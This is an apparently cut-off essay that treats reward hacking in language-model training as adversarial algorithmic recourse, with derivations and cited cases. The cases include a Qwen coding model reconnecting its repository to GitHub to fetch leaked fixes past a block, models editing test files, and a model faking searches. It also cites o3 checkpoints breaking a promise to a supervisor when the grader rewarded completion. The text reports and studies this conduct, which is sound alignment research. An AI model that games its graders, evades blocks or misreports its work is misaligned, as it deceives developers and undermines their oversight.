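# Reward Hacking as Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse

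## Algorithmic recourse and reward hacking

Algorithmic recourse is a set of changes that a person can make to turn a model's unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Research on it covers lending, hiring, insurance and similar settings, where a model scores people and the score determines what they get. Reward hacking is a failure in AI training in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the work the scores are meant to measure. The two problems have a similar mathematical form, in which a fixed rule scores a case and an optimiser searches for a small change to the case that raises the score.

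### A refused loan

Imagine a lender that looks at two facts about an applicant, annual income and card debt, both in thousands of pounds, and combines them in a linear score:

score = income − 2 × debt − 20

The lender approves any applicant who scores zero or more. Someone with an income of £30,000 and £8,000 of debt scores 30 − 16 − 20 = −6, so the lender refuses them.

The applicant needs six more points and could get them by earning another £6,000 or by paying off £3,000 of debt. Which route has the lower cost depends on how cost is measured. If every pound counts the same, the debt route costs 3 and the income route costs 6, so the applicant should pay down the debt. But suppose that incomes among the lender's customers typically lie £12,000 from the median, while debts typically lie only £2,000 from it. If cost is measured relative to that spread, the income route costs 0.5 (6 ÷ 12)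 and the debt route costs 1.5 (3 ÷ 2), so the applicant should look for a better-paid job instead.

The altered applicant, the one whom the lender would approve, is a counterfactual explanation: a nearby input that the model would have decided differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations in a discussion of European data protection law. Their example was a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. The attraction was practical, since a lender can give that information without explaining how its model works inside. To find the counterfactual, they solve

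min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ the altered data, f the model, y′ the score the applicant wants, and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises an x′ whose score differs from y′, and the second penalises an x′ far from x. λ sets the balance between them. In practice the procedure solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the score for x′ is close enough to y′.

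For d, Wachter and colleagues suggested the second of the two costs above, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adds up the results. They also showed that the choice of d can greatly alter which changes are recommended. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4, and barely changed the exam score. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation instead gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

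### What a person can change

That optimisation does not account for what a person can do. In the law school example, the solutions for Black students included becoming white, which exposes a bias in the network but is useless as advice.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, added the missing constraint. They look for an action a, a list of changes to the person's features x, that solves

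minimise cost(a; x)  subject to  f(x + a) = +1  and  a ∈ A(x)

where +1 is the favourable decision and A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. An immutable feature, such as age in a loan decision, allows only a change of zero. Others move one way: a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For linear models, a standard integer-programming solver then returns either the cheapest action or a proof that none exists. The proof is worth having, because a search that merely comes back empty may have missed something.

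Ustun and colleagues measured the cost of recourse in population percentiles. A cost of 0.25 means that every way to change the decision requires the person to move some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, they varied a routine setting that controls how many features the fitted model uses. Predictive accuracy barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. They traced that loss to a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. People who build a scoring rule therefore also determine how hard it is to pass, often without noticing.

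The same tools can list several easy routes for one person, a list that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. One route, for an applicant in a German credit dataset, was to cut the loan from 7,432 dollars to 912, shorten it from 36 months to 7, and get a telephone. A smaller, shorter loan is presumably easier to repay. The telephone has no obvious effect on repayment, yet the optimisation treats all three changes alike. If the imaginary lender above gave six points for having a telephone, the refused applicant could pass by getting one and be no better able to repay.

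Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers with methods for generating counterfactuals. Four of the properties by which researchers judge the results matter here:

- Validity: the model does give the altered input the desired decision.
- Proximity: the altered input lies close to the original.
- Sparsity: only a few features change.
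- Plausibility: the altered input resembles cases that occur in real data.

These properties can conflict. The shortest path across a decision boundary may pass through a region with no real applicants, in which case a path that stays among real applicants is longer. Plausibility also differs from actionability, which requires that the person be able to make the change. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. A student with the same record and a different birthplace is plausible, but the applicant cannot change their birthplace.

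Karimi and colleagues also distinguish distance from effort. The distance between two bank balances is the same in both directions, but spending money is easier than saving it. The distinction also matters when an AI model is what changes.

All of this assumes that the rule does not change. Verma and colleagues note that a counterfactual guarantees the outcome only if the lender is still using the same model when the applicant comes back.

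### Training against a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training draws outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. The score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the output's value by the designers' intended standard, and they usually cannot compute it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

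The two main forms of proxy reward are reward models and verifiers. A reward model is trained, typically on human choices between pairs of answers, to assign a number to any new answer. A verifier is a program, such as a test suite or a checker for mathematical answers. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build a verifier for software work. They take a public code repository as it stood before someone fixed a known bug, give the model being trained a description of the bug, and reward it if its code passes hidden tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it.

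Developers often do not let the policy chase the reward without limit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write the usual objective for training on human preferences as

maximise  average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where x is a prompt, y an output and r the proxy reward. The reference policy is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats: it is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of answer once in 100 attempts, and training makes the policy give that kind every time while changing nothing else. The policy has then moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a kind of answer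 that appeared once in 10,000 attempts, the move is about 9.2 nats. The number β is the price per nat, so a behaviour that was rare at the start has to earn more reward to be worth adopting. This already has the outline of a recourse problem, with a gain in score on one side and a cost of change on the other, and a short derivation makes the match exact.

In these terms, reward hacking happens when training moves probability onto outputs that earn the proxy reward without earning the true reward. A specific behaviour of this kind is called an exploit. Formal definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the true reward must fall as the proxy rises or only fail to rise with it.

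Misunderstood instructions do not fully explain such behaviour. Rogero reproduces 2025 figures from METR, which evaluates AI models, in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and when the prompt said "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

### Goblins and borrowed fixes

Two cases from 2026 show the process at work, one with a reward model and one with a verifier.

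After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". When OpenAI's staff compared outputs to the same task, the Nerdy reward scored those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2% of datasets. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI suspects a loop in which outputs from one model became training examples for the next.

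In recourse terms, adding a goblin to an answer is close to an ideal counterfactual, because it changes only a word or two and usually raises the score. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but not conclusive, since the comparison used outputs the model happened to produce, and answers with goblins may be livelier in other ways too.

In the other case, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes training a coding model on real software bugs with hidden tests as the reward. The fix for each bug was already published on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Because a copy of the repository could leak that fix, the team removed the usual traces: the links to the online original, the branches and the tags. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, the model still obtained the fix it was supposed to work out, by running commands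 that reconnected the local copy to GitHub or downloaded the project's history again.

The Qwen Team could not cut the network connection because the model also needed it for legitimate work, such as installing packages or reading documentation. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word for network access, and told the model that the action was prohibited. The team says manual inspection then confirmed that the hacking was effectively gone. That judgement relies on people reading transcripts, and they most easily find exploits they already know about.

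In the run with the block in place, the average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130 over the course of training, whereas downloading a finished fix takes a handful of commands. This difference in effort may also explain when models look for the answer. Gui tested coding models in a sealed environment that held no leaked answers, and found that they rarely tried to obtain one on easy problems. On hard problems, they typically began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. In recourse theory, this would be because the honest route had become the harder one. Gui's own explanation is that the models had learned the shortcut earlier, in training environments that did leak answers. The two explanations can both be true, since the earlier training would have made the shortcut easier.

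### The correspondence

| Algorithmic recourse | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| The applicant | The policy |
| Features, such as income and debt | Outputs, and the probability of each |
| The lender's decision rule | The proxy reward, from a reward model or a verifier |
| The effort of changing | Departure from the reference policy, in nats |

Reward hacking is then recourse of an adversarial kind: a low-cost change that wins a better score and defeats the purpose of scoring.

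No published work appears to set out this whole correspondence, so the table combines pieces from several sources. The nearest precursor in work on recourse is a short proposal by Ustun and colleagues for "pricing incentives". They suggest calculating the easiest route to approval twice, first allowing changes only to features that cause creditworthiness, such as income, and then also allowing changes to easily manipulated features, such as social media presence. The difference would show how strong an incentive people have to game the credit score. In work on reward hacking, Wang and colleagues observe that surface features such as length and formatting are easier to generate than better reasoning, so optimisation moves towards them. Their remark is qualitative and doesn't include a unit for measuring this difference in effort.

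Another, older link is through adversarial perturbations, which are tiny alterations to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues called the smallest such alteration "a counterfactual by a different name". Karimi and colleagues accept the mathematical parallel but stress that counterfactuals are meant to inform a person, while adversarial perturbations are meant to fool one.

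The analogy is imperfect because an applicant needs to cross a threshold only once, whereas a policy usually gains from every increase in its average reward. An applicant is also a single point in feature space, while a policy is a distribution that can use an exploit on some prompts and not on others.

Cost is the most doubtful row of the table. KL divergence measures how unusual a behaviour is for the reference policy, which may not match how much work the behaviour takes. A long, fluent but empty answer may add very few nats if the reference policy was already likely to write that way, while a single odd command may add many. This is the same gap between distance and effort, and a prediction based on one could fail where a prediction based on the other succeeds.

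### Four premises

If the correspondence holds, developers might be able to predict exploits before training by searching for low-effort changes that raise the reward, as a recourse tool does for a credit score. This approach depends on four premises.

1. Training favours cheap changes. The KL penalty builds this into the objective, but an objective on paper does not settle what a real training run does. The Qwen exploits emerged late in training. That would fit a change that was expensive at first, and it would equally fit a model that had only then become skilled enough to make it.

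2. An observer can tell gaming from improvement. Gaming raises the score alone, while improvement raises the score by raising what it is meant to measure. The telephone and the pay rise are easy to sort. The goblins are harder, because playfulness was what the designers had asked for, and OpenAI itself says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. It was the repetition that made the habit a fault.

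3. A search of the reward can find the exploits. For a linear credit score with a known list of features, a solver can find every cheap route or prove that there is none. Text has no such list of features. An agent that can run commands raises a further difficulty, since the weakness may lie outside the scoring program altogether. The hidden tests in the Qwen case were checking what they were supposed to check, and the leak was in the surroundings.

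4. Cost predicts which exploits appear. This is the most ambitious of the four, and a forecast made under easier conditions suggests how hard it may be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations through finished but unreleased OpenAI models to estimate how often each would misbehave. One of the behaviours was an exploit that they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real environment. They also had the trained model in hand. A forecast from cost alone would have only the reward and the reference policy to work with.

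## Reinforcement learning as a search for the least costly change

The first premise, that training favours small changes, can be stated exactly. With a KL penalty, the best policy reaches its average reward with the smallest possible departure from the reference policy. Finding this policy is the same kind of problem as finding the easiest way for a refused applicant to get approved. So when an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, whichever was more common at the start remains more common under the best policy. Real training runs only approximate this ideal, and a model that has learned to reason about its grader may depart from it further.

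### Two problems with one Lagrangian

Recourse looks for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a)  subject to  score(x + a) ≥ t

where x is the applicant's features and t the pass mark. Now let x stand for a prompt, π for the policy, π_ref for the reference policy and ρ for the average proxy reward that the policy has to reach. The training problem is then

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  average of r(x, y) under π ≥ ρ

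The standard way to handle a constraint is to replace it with a charge. A multiplier λ sets a price on each unit by which the score falls short, and the solver minimises the total, known as the Lagrangian:

recourse:  cost(a) + λ · (t − score(x + a))

training:  KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · (ρ − average reward)

For a fixed λ, the targets t and ρ are constants and have no effect on which solution is best. Dropping ρ, dividing the training line by λ and reversing its sign leaves

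maximise  average reward − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the usual training objective, with β = 1/λ. Developers normally choose β and accept the average reward that results, but they could equally well set a target average reward and solve for β.

The method works better for policies than for many credit scores. Average reward is a linear function of the policy's probabilities, and KL divergence curves upwards, so every target between the reference policy's reward and the maximum corresponds to some β. In the earlier loan example, cost and score were both linear, so a fixed λ leads to either no change or unlimited change. Some recourse models avoid this by making cost grow with the square of the change.

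The closest published precedent comes from research on explaining policies. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, asked what smallest change to a policy would bring its average return (its total reward per attempt) to a chosen target, higher or lower. They minimise

|J(π) − R_target| + k · KL(π_0 ‖ π)

where J(π) is the average return, π_0 the original policy and k the weight on distance. They proved that when the target is the highest possible return, this is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, a family of reinforcement learning methods that limit how far each update moves the policy. The proof covers a version that periodically resets π_0 to the current policy. Deshmukh and colleagues added the resets because a fixed starting point held the policy back from its target. In one test, a policy that balanced a pole with an average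 return of 236 needed about 10 resets to reach 250 and about 303 to reach 450.

They aimed to show people how a policy could do better or worse, and did not consider rewards that fail to measure what designers want. *BXRL* (2026) extends the method from a target return to a target rate for one behaviour, such as how often a simulated car collides. This could in principle find the smallest policy change that produces a given exploit, although there may be several equally small changes, and different starting points may lead to different ones.

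### The optimal policy

The training problem has a solution that fits on one line. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Fix a prompt, and let μ be the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the objective with respect to π(y), the probability of one output, and setting the result to zero gives

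r(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + μ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials,

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the values must be divided by their total, usually written Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on that output's reward.

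Two outputs with the same reward get the same factor, so for any β, the ratio between their probabilities is the same as before training. If their rewards differ, each additional β of reward multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by e, or about 2.7.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can also lead to different policies, because the policy depends on the size of the differences in reward.

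### What a behaviour costs

If a behaviour has probability p under the reference policy, a policy that always shows it must have a KL divergence from the reference of at least −ln p nats. This gives the earlier figures of 4.6 nats for a behaviour seen once in 100 attempts and 9.2 for one seen once in 10,000. The divergence is smallest when the probability of every output that shows the behaviour is multiplied by 1/p. Changing the proportions among those outputs would increase it.

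*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the corresponding result for rewards of 0 or 1. Among all policies with an average reward of 1, the closest to the original in KL divergence discards the original's failures and keeps its successes in the same relative proportions.

A policy can also adopt a behaviour part of the way. Raising its probability from p to q costs at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

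Raising a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 50% requires a change of 1.6 nats, while raising it from 1% to 100% requires 4.6, so most of the change is needed to go beyond 50%.

Ustun and colleagues proposed a very similar cost for applicants. The cost of raising one feature is the logarithm of the share of people above the old level divided by the share above the new one (the published formula has the opposite sign). Moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th costs ln(50/45), or 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs ln(10/5), or 0.69. For someone starting at the bottom, the cost is −ln of the share of people above the target level. This is the policy's cost with people in place of outputs, so both formulas measure how rare the target is rather than how much effort it takes to reach.

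The order of the two policies inside the KL term matters too. Deshmukh and colleagues measure from the old policy to the new one, whereas the training penalty uses the distance from the new policy to the old. If a behaviour's probability rises to 99%, the KL divergence in the training penalty is 4.5 nats if the behaviour started at 1% and 9.1 if it started at 0.01%. In the other direction, the values are 4.5 and 4.6. A distance measured from the old policy therefore mostly reflects how much of the old behaviour has gone, and barely depends on how rare the new behaviour was.

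A similar calculation covers best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It applies pressure from the reward without any training. Let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. Ordinary sampling makes every u equally likely, while best-of-n makes u more likely by a factor of n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under best-of-n:

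ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln u is −1/n. This is exact if no two outputs tie and an upper bound if some do. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats, best-of-100 at most 3.6 and best-of-10,000 at most 8.2. If the only behaviour that earned any reward had a probability of 1%, best-of-100 would find it 63% of the time. The move would then be only 2.3 nats, because all the other outputs tie.

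### An easy prompt and a hard one

This example uses two coding prompts and sets β to 0.1. An honest solution and an exploit that passes the tests each earn a reward of 1, while a failure earns 0. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response that earns 1 by e^10, or about 22,000, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. In the table, the net value is the reward minus 0.1 times the cost in nats.

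| Behaviour | Probability at the start | Cost of doing only this | Net value | Share in the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt: honest solution | 20% | 1.6 nats | 0.84 | 95% |
| Easy prompt: exploit | 1% | 4.6 nats | 0.54 | 5% |
| Easy prompt: failure | 79% | 0.2 nats | −0.02 | 0.02% |
| Hard prompt: honest solution | 0.01% | 9.2 nats | 0.08 | 1% |
| Hard prompt: exploit | 1% | 4.6 nats | 0.54 | 99% |
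| Hard prompt: failure | 98.99% | 0.01 nats | −0.001 | 0.4% |

The same exploit is available on both prompts, with the same reward and cost. It becomes dominant on the hard prompt because the honest solution there costs twice as much. Gui's finding that coding models rarely looked for leaked answers on easy problems fits this pattern, but the example does not establish that cost was the reason.

On the hard prompt, a stronger KL penalty makes the exploit less common but doesn't favor the honest solution. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces the exploit's share from 99% to 60%, but failures make up the difference, and the honest solution's share falls to 0.6%. The exploit is still 100 times as common as the honest solution, as it was before training. Changing β can change this ratio only if the two solutions earn different rewards.

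The necessary difference is β · ln 100, or 0.46. If a check withheld the reward from 46% of exploit attempts, the exploit and the honest solution would become equally common. Without the exploit, the honest solution would make up 69% of the optimal policy on the hard prompt, so the exploit also displaces honest work that training could produce.

### What training does in practice

Many training runs have no KL penalty. Without one, any mixture of honest solutions and exploits is optimal on these prompts, as long as it includes no failures. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) shows that such ties make the optimal policy unstable, so a tiny change in the reward can cause a sudden jump in behaviour. A bonus of 0.01 for honest solutions would make a wholly honest policy the only optimal one on the hard prompt. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the same bonus would only reduce the odds of an exploit over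 an honest solution from 100:1 to about 90:1. Xu also proves that a related term, which rewards variety in the outputs, restores stability.

If reinforcement learning still tends toward small changes in runs without a penalty, that tendency must come from the training process itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence of this tendency. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy, reinforcement learning had changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples from an outside source.

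Reinforcement learning seems to change the model less because the model learns from its own samples. In the science task, a variant that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning. Methods that used outside examples changed the model more, even when those examples included wrong answers to avoid.

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training (the usual form of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring samples more likely) ends at the perfect-scoring policy closest to the starting point. Their experiments support the general tendency towards nearby policies more than the exact result. They mostly measured distance from the old policy to the new, and distance in that direction barely depends on how rare a new behaviour was under the old policy. In a toy task where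 they could calculate the closest solution, supervised training on that solution preserved old skills better than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that reinforcement learning came near the minimum distance without reaching it.

A different idealisation gives a stronger advantage to the commoner behaviour. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a policy with one adjustable number for each outcome. They showed that, when training simply maximises average reward, the probabilities p of two outcomes i and j change according to

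rate of change of ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is the outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Two outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, but the commoner one gets the larger push because training samples it more often. Its lead therefore grows.

The equation from Sinha and colleagues applies directly to the two prompts, although they do not discuss exploits. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time on the easy prompt, the honest solution has gone from 20 times as likely as the exploit to about 370 times as likely. On the hard prompt, the exploit has gone from 100 times as likely as the honest solution to almost 10,000 times as likely. The optimal policy with a KL penalty would have kept both ratios at their starting values.

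In their experiments, GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, showed a similar collapse. On a grid with four equally good regions, it put most of its probability on one. Language models are more complicated than either theory assumes, because the same weights produce every behaviour. Still, under both theories, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours does not lose its lead.

### Reinforcement without planning

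An applicant who receives recourse advice knows the goal and chooses a route to it, but a policy in training need not know that a reward exists. Reinforcement learning is often described as if the policy were pursuing reward. Turner objects to this description in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not automatically give the model a desire for more.

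In Turner's example, a person presses a button that gives a robot reward when they see it put rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and picking up rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward, but it has never been reinforced for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to seize it.

Turner argues that selecting for policies that get a high reward need not produce policies that try to maximise reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as clean floors. Proofs that a learner will find an optimal policy typically assume that it tries everything, which real systems do not do.

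This is a good objection to saying that a policy looks for loopholes the way a person would. But the least-cost account needs only the weaker claim that training changes the policy *as if* something were weighing reward against cost. Sinha and colleagues' equation shows how this can happen without a plan. The reinforcement a behaviour gets is how often it occurs multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, so rare behaviours get little reinforcement even if they would score well.

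However, some models do seem to take account of their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They cite Turner's point that a model can reliably earn reward without doing this. Good scores alone cannot show whether a model is reward-seeking, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs and watched for changes in behaviour.

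In one experiment, two copies of a model were each trained on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, its beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does. The documents gave the grader and users different preferences because a model told only the grader's preference might have assumed that users shared it.

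Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. The results changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, with no grader involved, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

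The largest differences came from an honesty test, in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

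These numbers come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the extra training may have changed the models in unintended ways. They are still good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on what it thinks will score well. Turner allowed for weaker motives of this kind and had not analysed models that start with language pretraining, so the results mostly narrow the objection rather than refute it.

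They also complicate the idea of cost. If a model learns each exploit separately, the exploit's starting probability is a reasonable guide to its cost. But a general habit of working out what the grader checks could have a high one-time cost and then lower the cost of many exploits, including some the model has never tried. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat by editing test files. On short Python tasks, it shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, although the documents never mentioned editing tests. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

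### Where the mapping is loose

Recourse concerns one applicant, whereas a policy answers many prompts. With a single β, the optimal policy weighs reward against cost on each prompt separately. If 90% of prompts resemble the easy one above and 10% resemble the hard one, the overall exploit rate is 14%, and the hard prompts account for about 70% of the exploits. An average cost across all prompts would not show this concentration. In a real network, what the model learns on one prompt can also affect its answers to others. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt that had originally encouraged them, so an exploit learned on hard problems may also appear on easy ones.

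A recourse tool has access to the scoring rule when it recommends a change. Training has only the scores of the outputs it has sampled, and it changes the policy through weights that affect many behaviours at once. Karimi and colleagues distinguish a counterfactual explanation, which describes a profile that would have succeeded, from a recommendation, which gives an action and its effects under a causal model. For example, paying off debt can also raise an applicant's credit score, which nobody can change directly. The optimal policy π* is like the successful profile, because it does not specify the weight updates that would produce it or their side effects.

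Most training runs also stop before they reach the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an exact formula for how far a policy π still has to go:

β · ln Z − (average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the gap between the best possible value of the objective, β · ln Z, and the value π achieves. On the hard prompt, the best possible value is 0.541. A policy that always uses the exploit achieves 0.539, and an untrained policy achieves 0.010. A policy that always solves the problem honestly gets the full reward but achieves only 0.079, because it has moved so far from the reference policy.

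The formula gives the remaining distance but not the path, and two policies at the same distance can produce different mixtures of exploits and failures. Sampling also limits what training can reinforce. In 1,600 attempts at the hard prompt, the untrained policy would produce about 16 exploits on average, with only a 15% chance of producing any honest solutions. A run of that length would probably have no honest solution to reinforce, even though a small share of the optimal policy's outputs are honest solutions. Experiments are needed to determine whether rarer exploits also appear later in training.

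## Gaming and improvement

The least-cost calculation does not distinguish an exploit from an honest solution. In the example with the two coding prompts, both earned a reward of 1, and only the labels distinguished them. An observer needs a standard outside the reward to say that a policy has gamed it. Some researchers ask whether the final output deserves its score, while others ask whether the change that raised the score also raised true quality. The answers can differ. The second question suits training better, but answering it requires causal knowledge that neither the reward nor the reference policy provides.

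### Advice and attack

Software for advising an applicant and software for attacking a classifier often return the same answer. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter and colleagues' method with two standard attacks, C&W and DeepFool. They considered models whose score near the applicant is linear, w · x + b, and proved that for certain settings all three methods change the applicant's features by

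(target score − current score) / ‖w‖² × w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the shortest move that reaches the target, if distance means ordinary straight-line distance.

The imaginary lender's rule, income − 2 × debt − 20, has weights of 1 and −2, so ‖w‖² is 5. The refused applicant was six points short. The formula therefore gives a rise of £1,200 in income and a cut of £2,400 in debt, whether an adviser or an attacker uses it. The calculation does not measure whether the applicant would become more likely to repay.

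Limiting the search to realistic inputs doesn't separate counterfactual methods from adversarial attacks either. Some methods of both kinds limit it with a generative model trained on real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that two such methods, one counterfactual and one adversarial, have the same objective if they share the generative model and every feature is free to change. In experiments, the outputs of these two methods were more alike than those of the other pairs.

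Browne and Swift (2020) concluded in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In their view, the two differ in meaning, since a person can understand "earn more" but not a list of altered pixels.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees, and asks the reader to imagine an image classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals. For a handwritten 3, the nearest image that it labels as a 9 is a real 9. But it has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it, so the two concepts cannot be the same.

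Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the closest input to the original that the model classifies differently. An adversarial example must also be misclassified, but it need not be the closest such input, only within some chosen distance of the original. In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant could get approved by earning €5,000 more a year and having one loan fewer, or by claiming to own two more pets than she does.

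The same search tends to produce advice for loan applicants but attacks on image classifiers because images have so many pixels. The training images cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, so the nearest image with a different label probably lies where the model's labels are unreliable. Credit models have few features, with simpler relations between them, so the model is more often right about the nearest applicant it approves. Reward models for text are more like image classifiers, since there are vastly more possible answers than any training set contains.

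In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues turned Freiesleben's distinction into a goal. In their example, a bank's model scores applicants but a panel of experts makes the final decision, so an applicant who satisfies only the model gains nothing. Good advice, which they call non-adversarial recourse, recommends a small change that alters the model's decision and that the panel agrees with.

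They then looked for design choices that produce it. They ran three recourse methods and three attacks on four datasets, which covered law school grades, two kinds of credit, and criminal reoffending. A simple program stood in for the panel, taking a majority vote of the five past cases most similar to the applicant's on a subset of the features. If the panel refused, the applicant went 10% further in the same direction and tried again, up to five times.

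The attacks often gave better advice than Wachter and colleagues' method did. Leemann and colleagues think this is because recourse methods look for the smallest change and stop as soon as the model's decision flips, while attacks go further. Weighting the features differently when measuring the size of a change made only a small difference. The quality of the model mattered more. When Leemann and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but recourse became clearly more adversarial. Training the model to resist attacks also helped, substantially on the law school data and less elsewhere.

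If the same holds for reinforcement learning, developers would do better to repair a reward than to adjust the penalties on different changes. But that is a large extrapolation from four tables of personal data. The simulated panel's judgments are also based only on an applicant's features, so they cannot show whether a change caused anything.

### What the change causes

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses someone who would have repaid, then approves them because they got a telephone. The approval is correct, so the new application is not an adversarial example, but the telephone did not make them more likely to repay. Another applicant might pay off some debt and be approved, but still be a bad risk. That approval is a mistake, even though the applicant improved.

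*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the underlying fact. In its example, a model screens hospital visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. Cough drops may get a visitor past the model without affecting whether they are infected, while a vaccination lowers the risk of infection.

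Their method finds the least costly action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ

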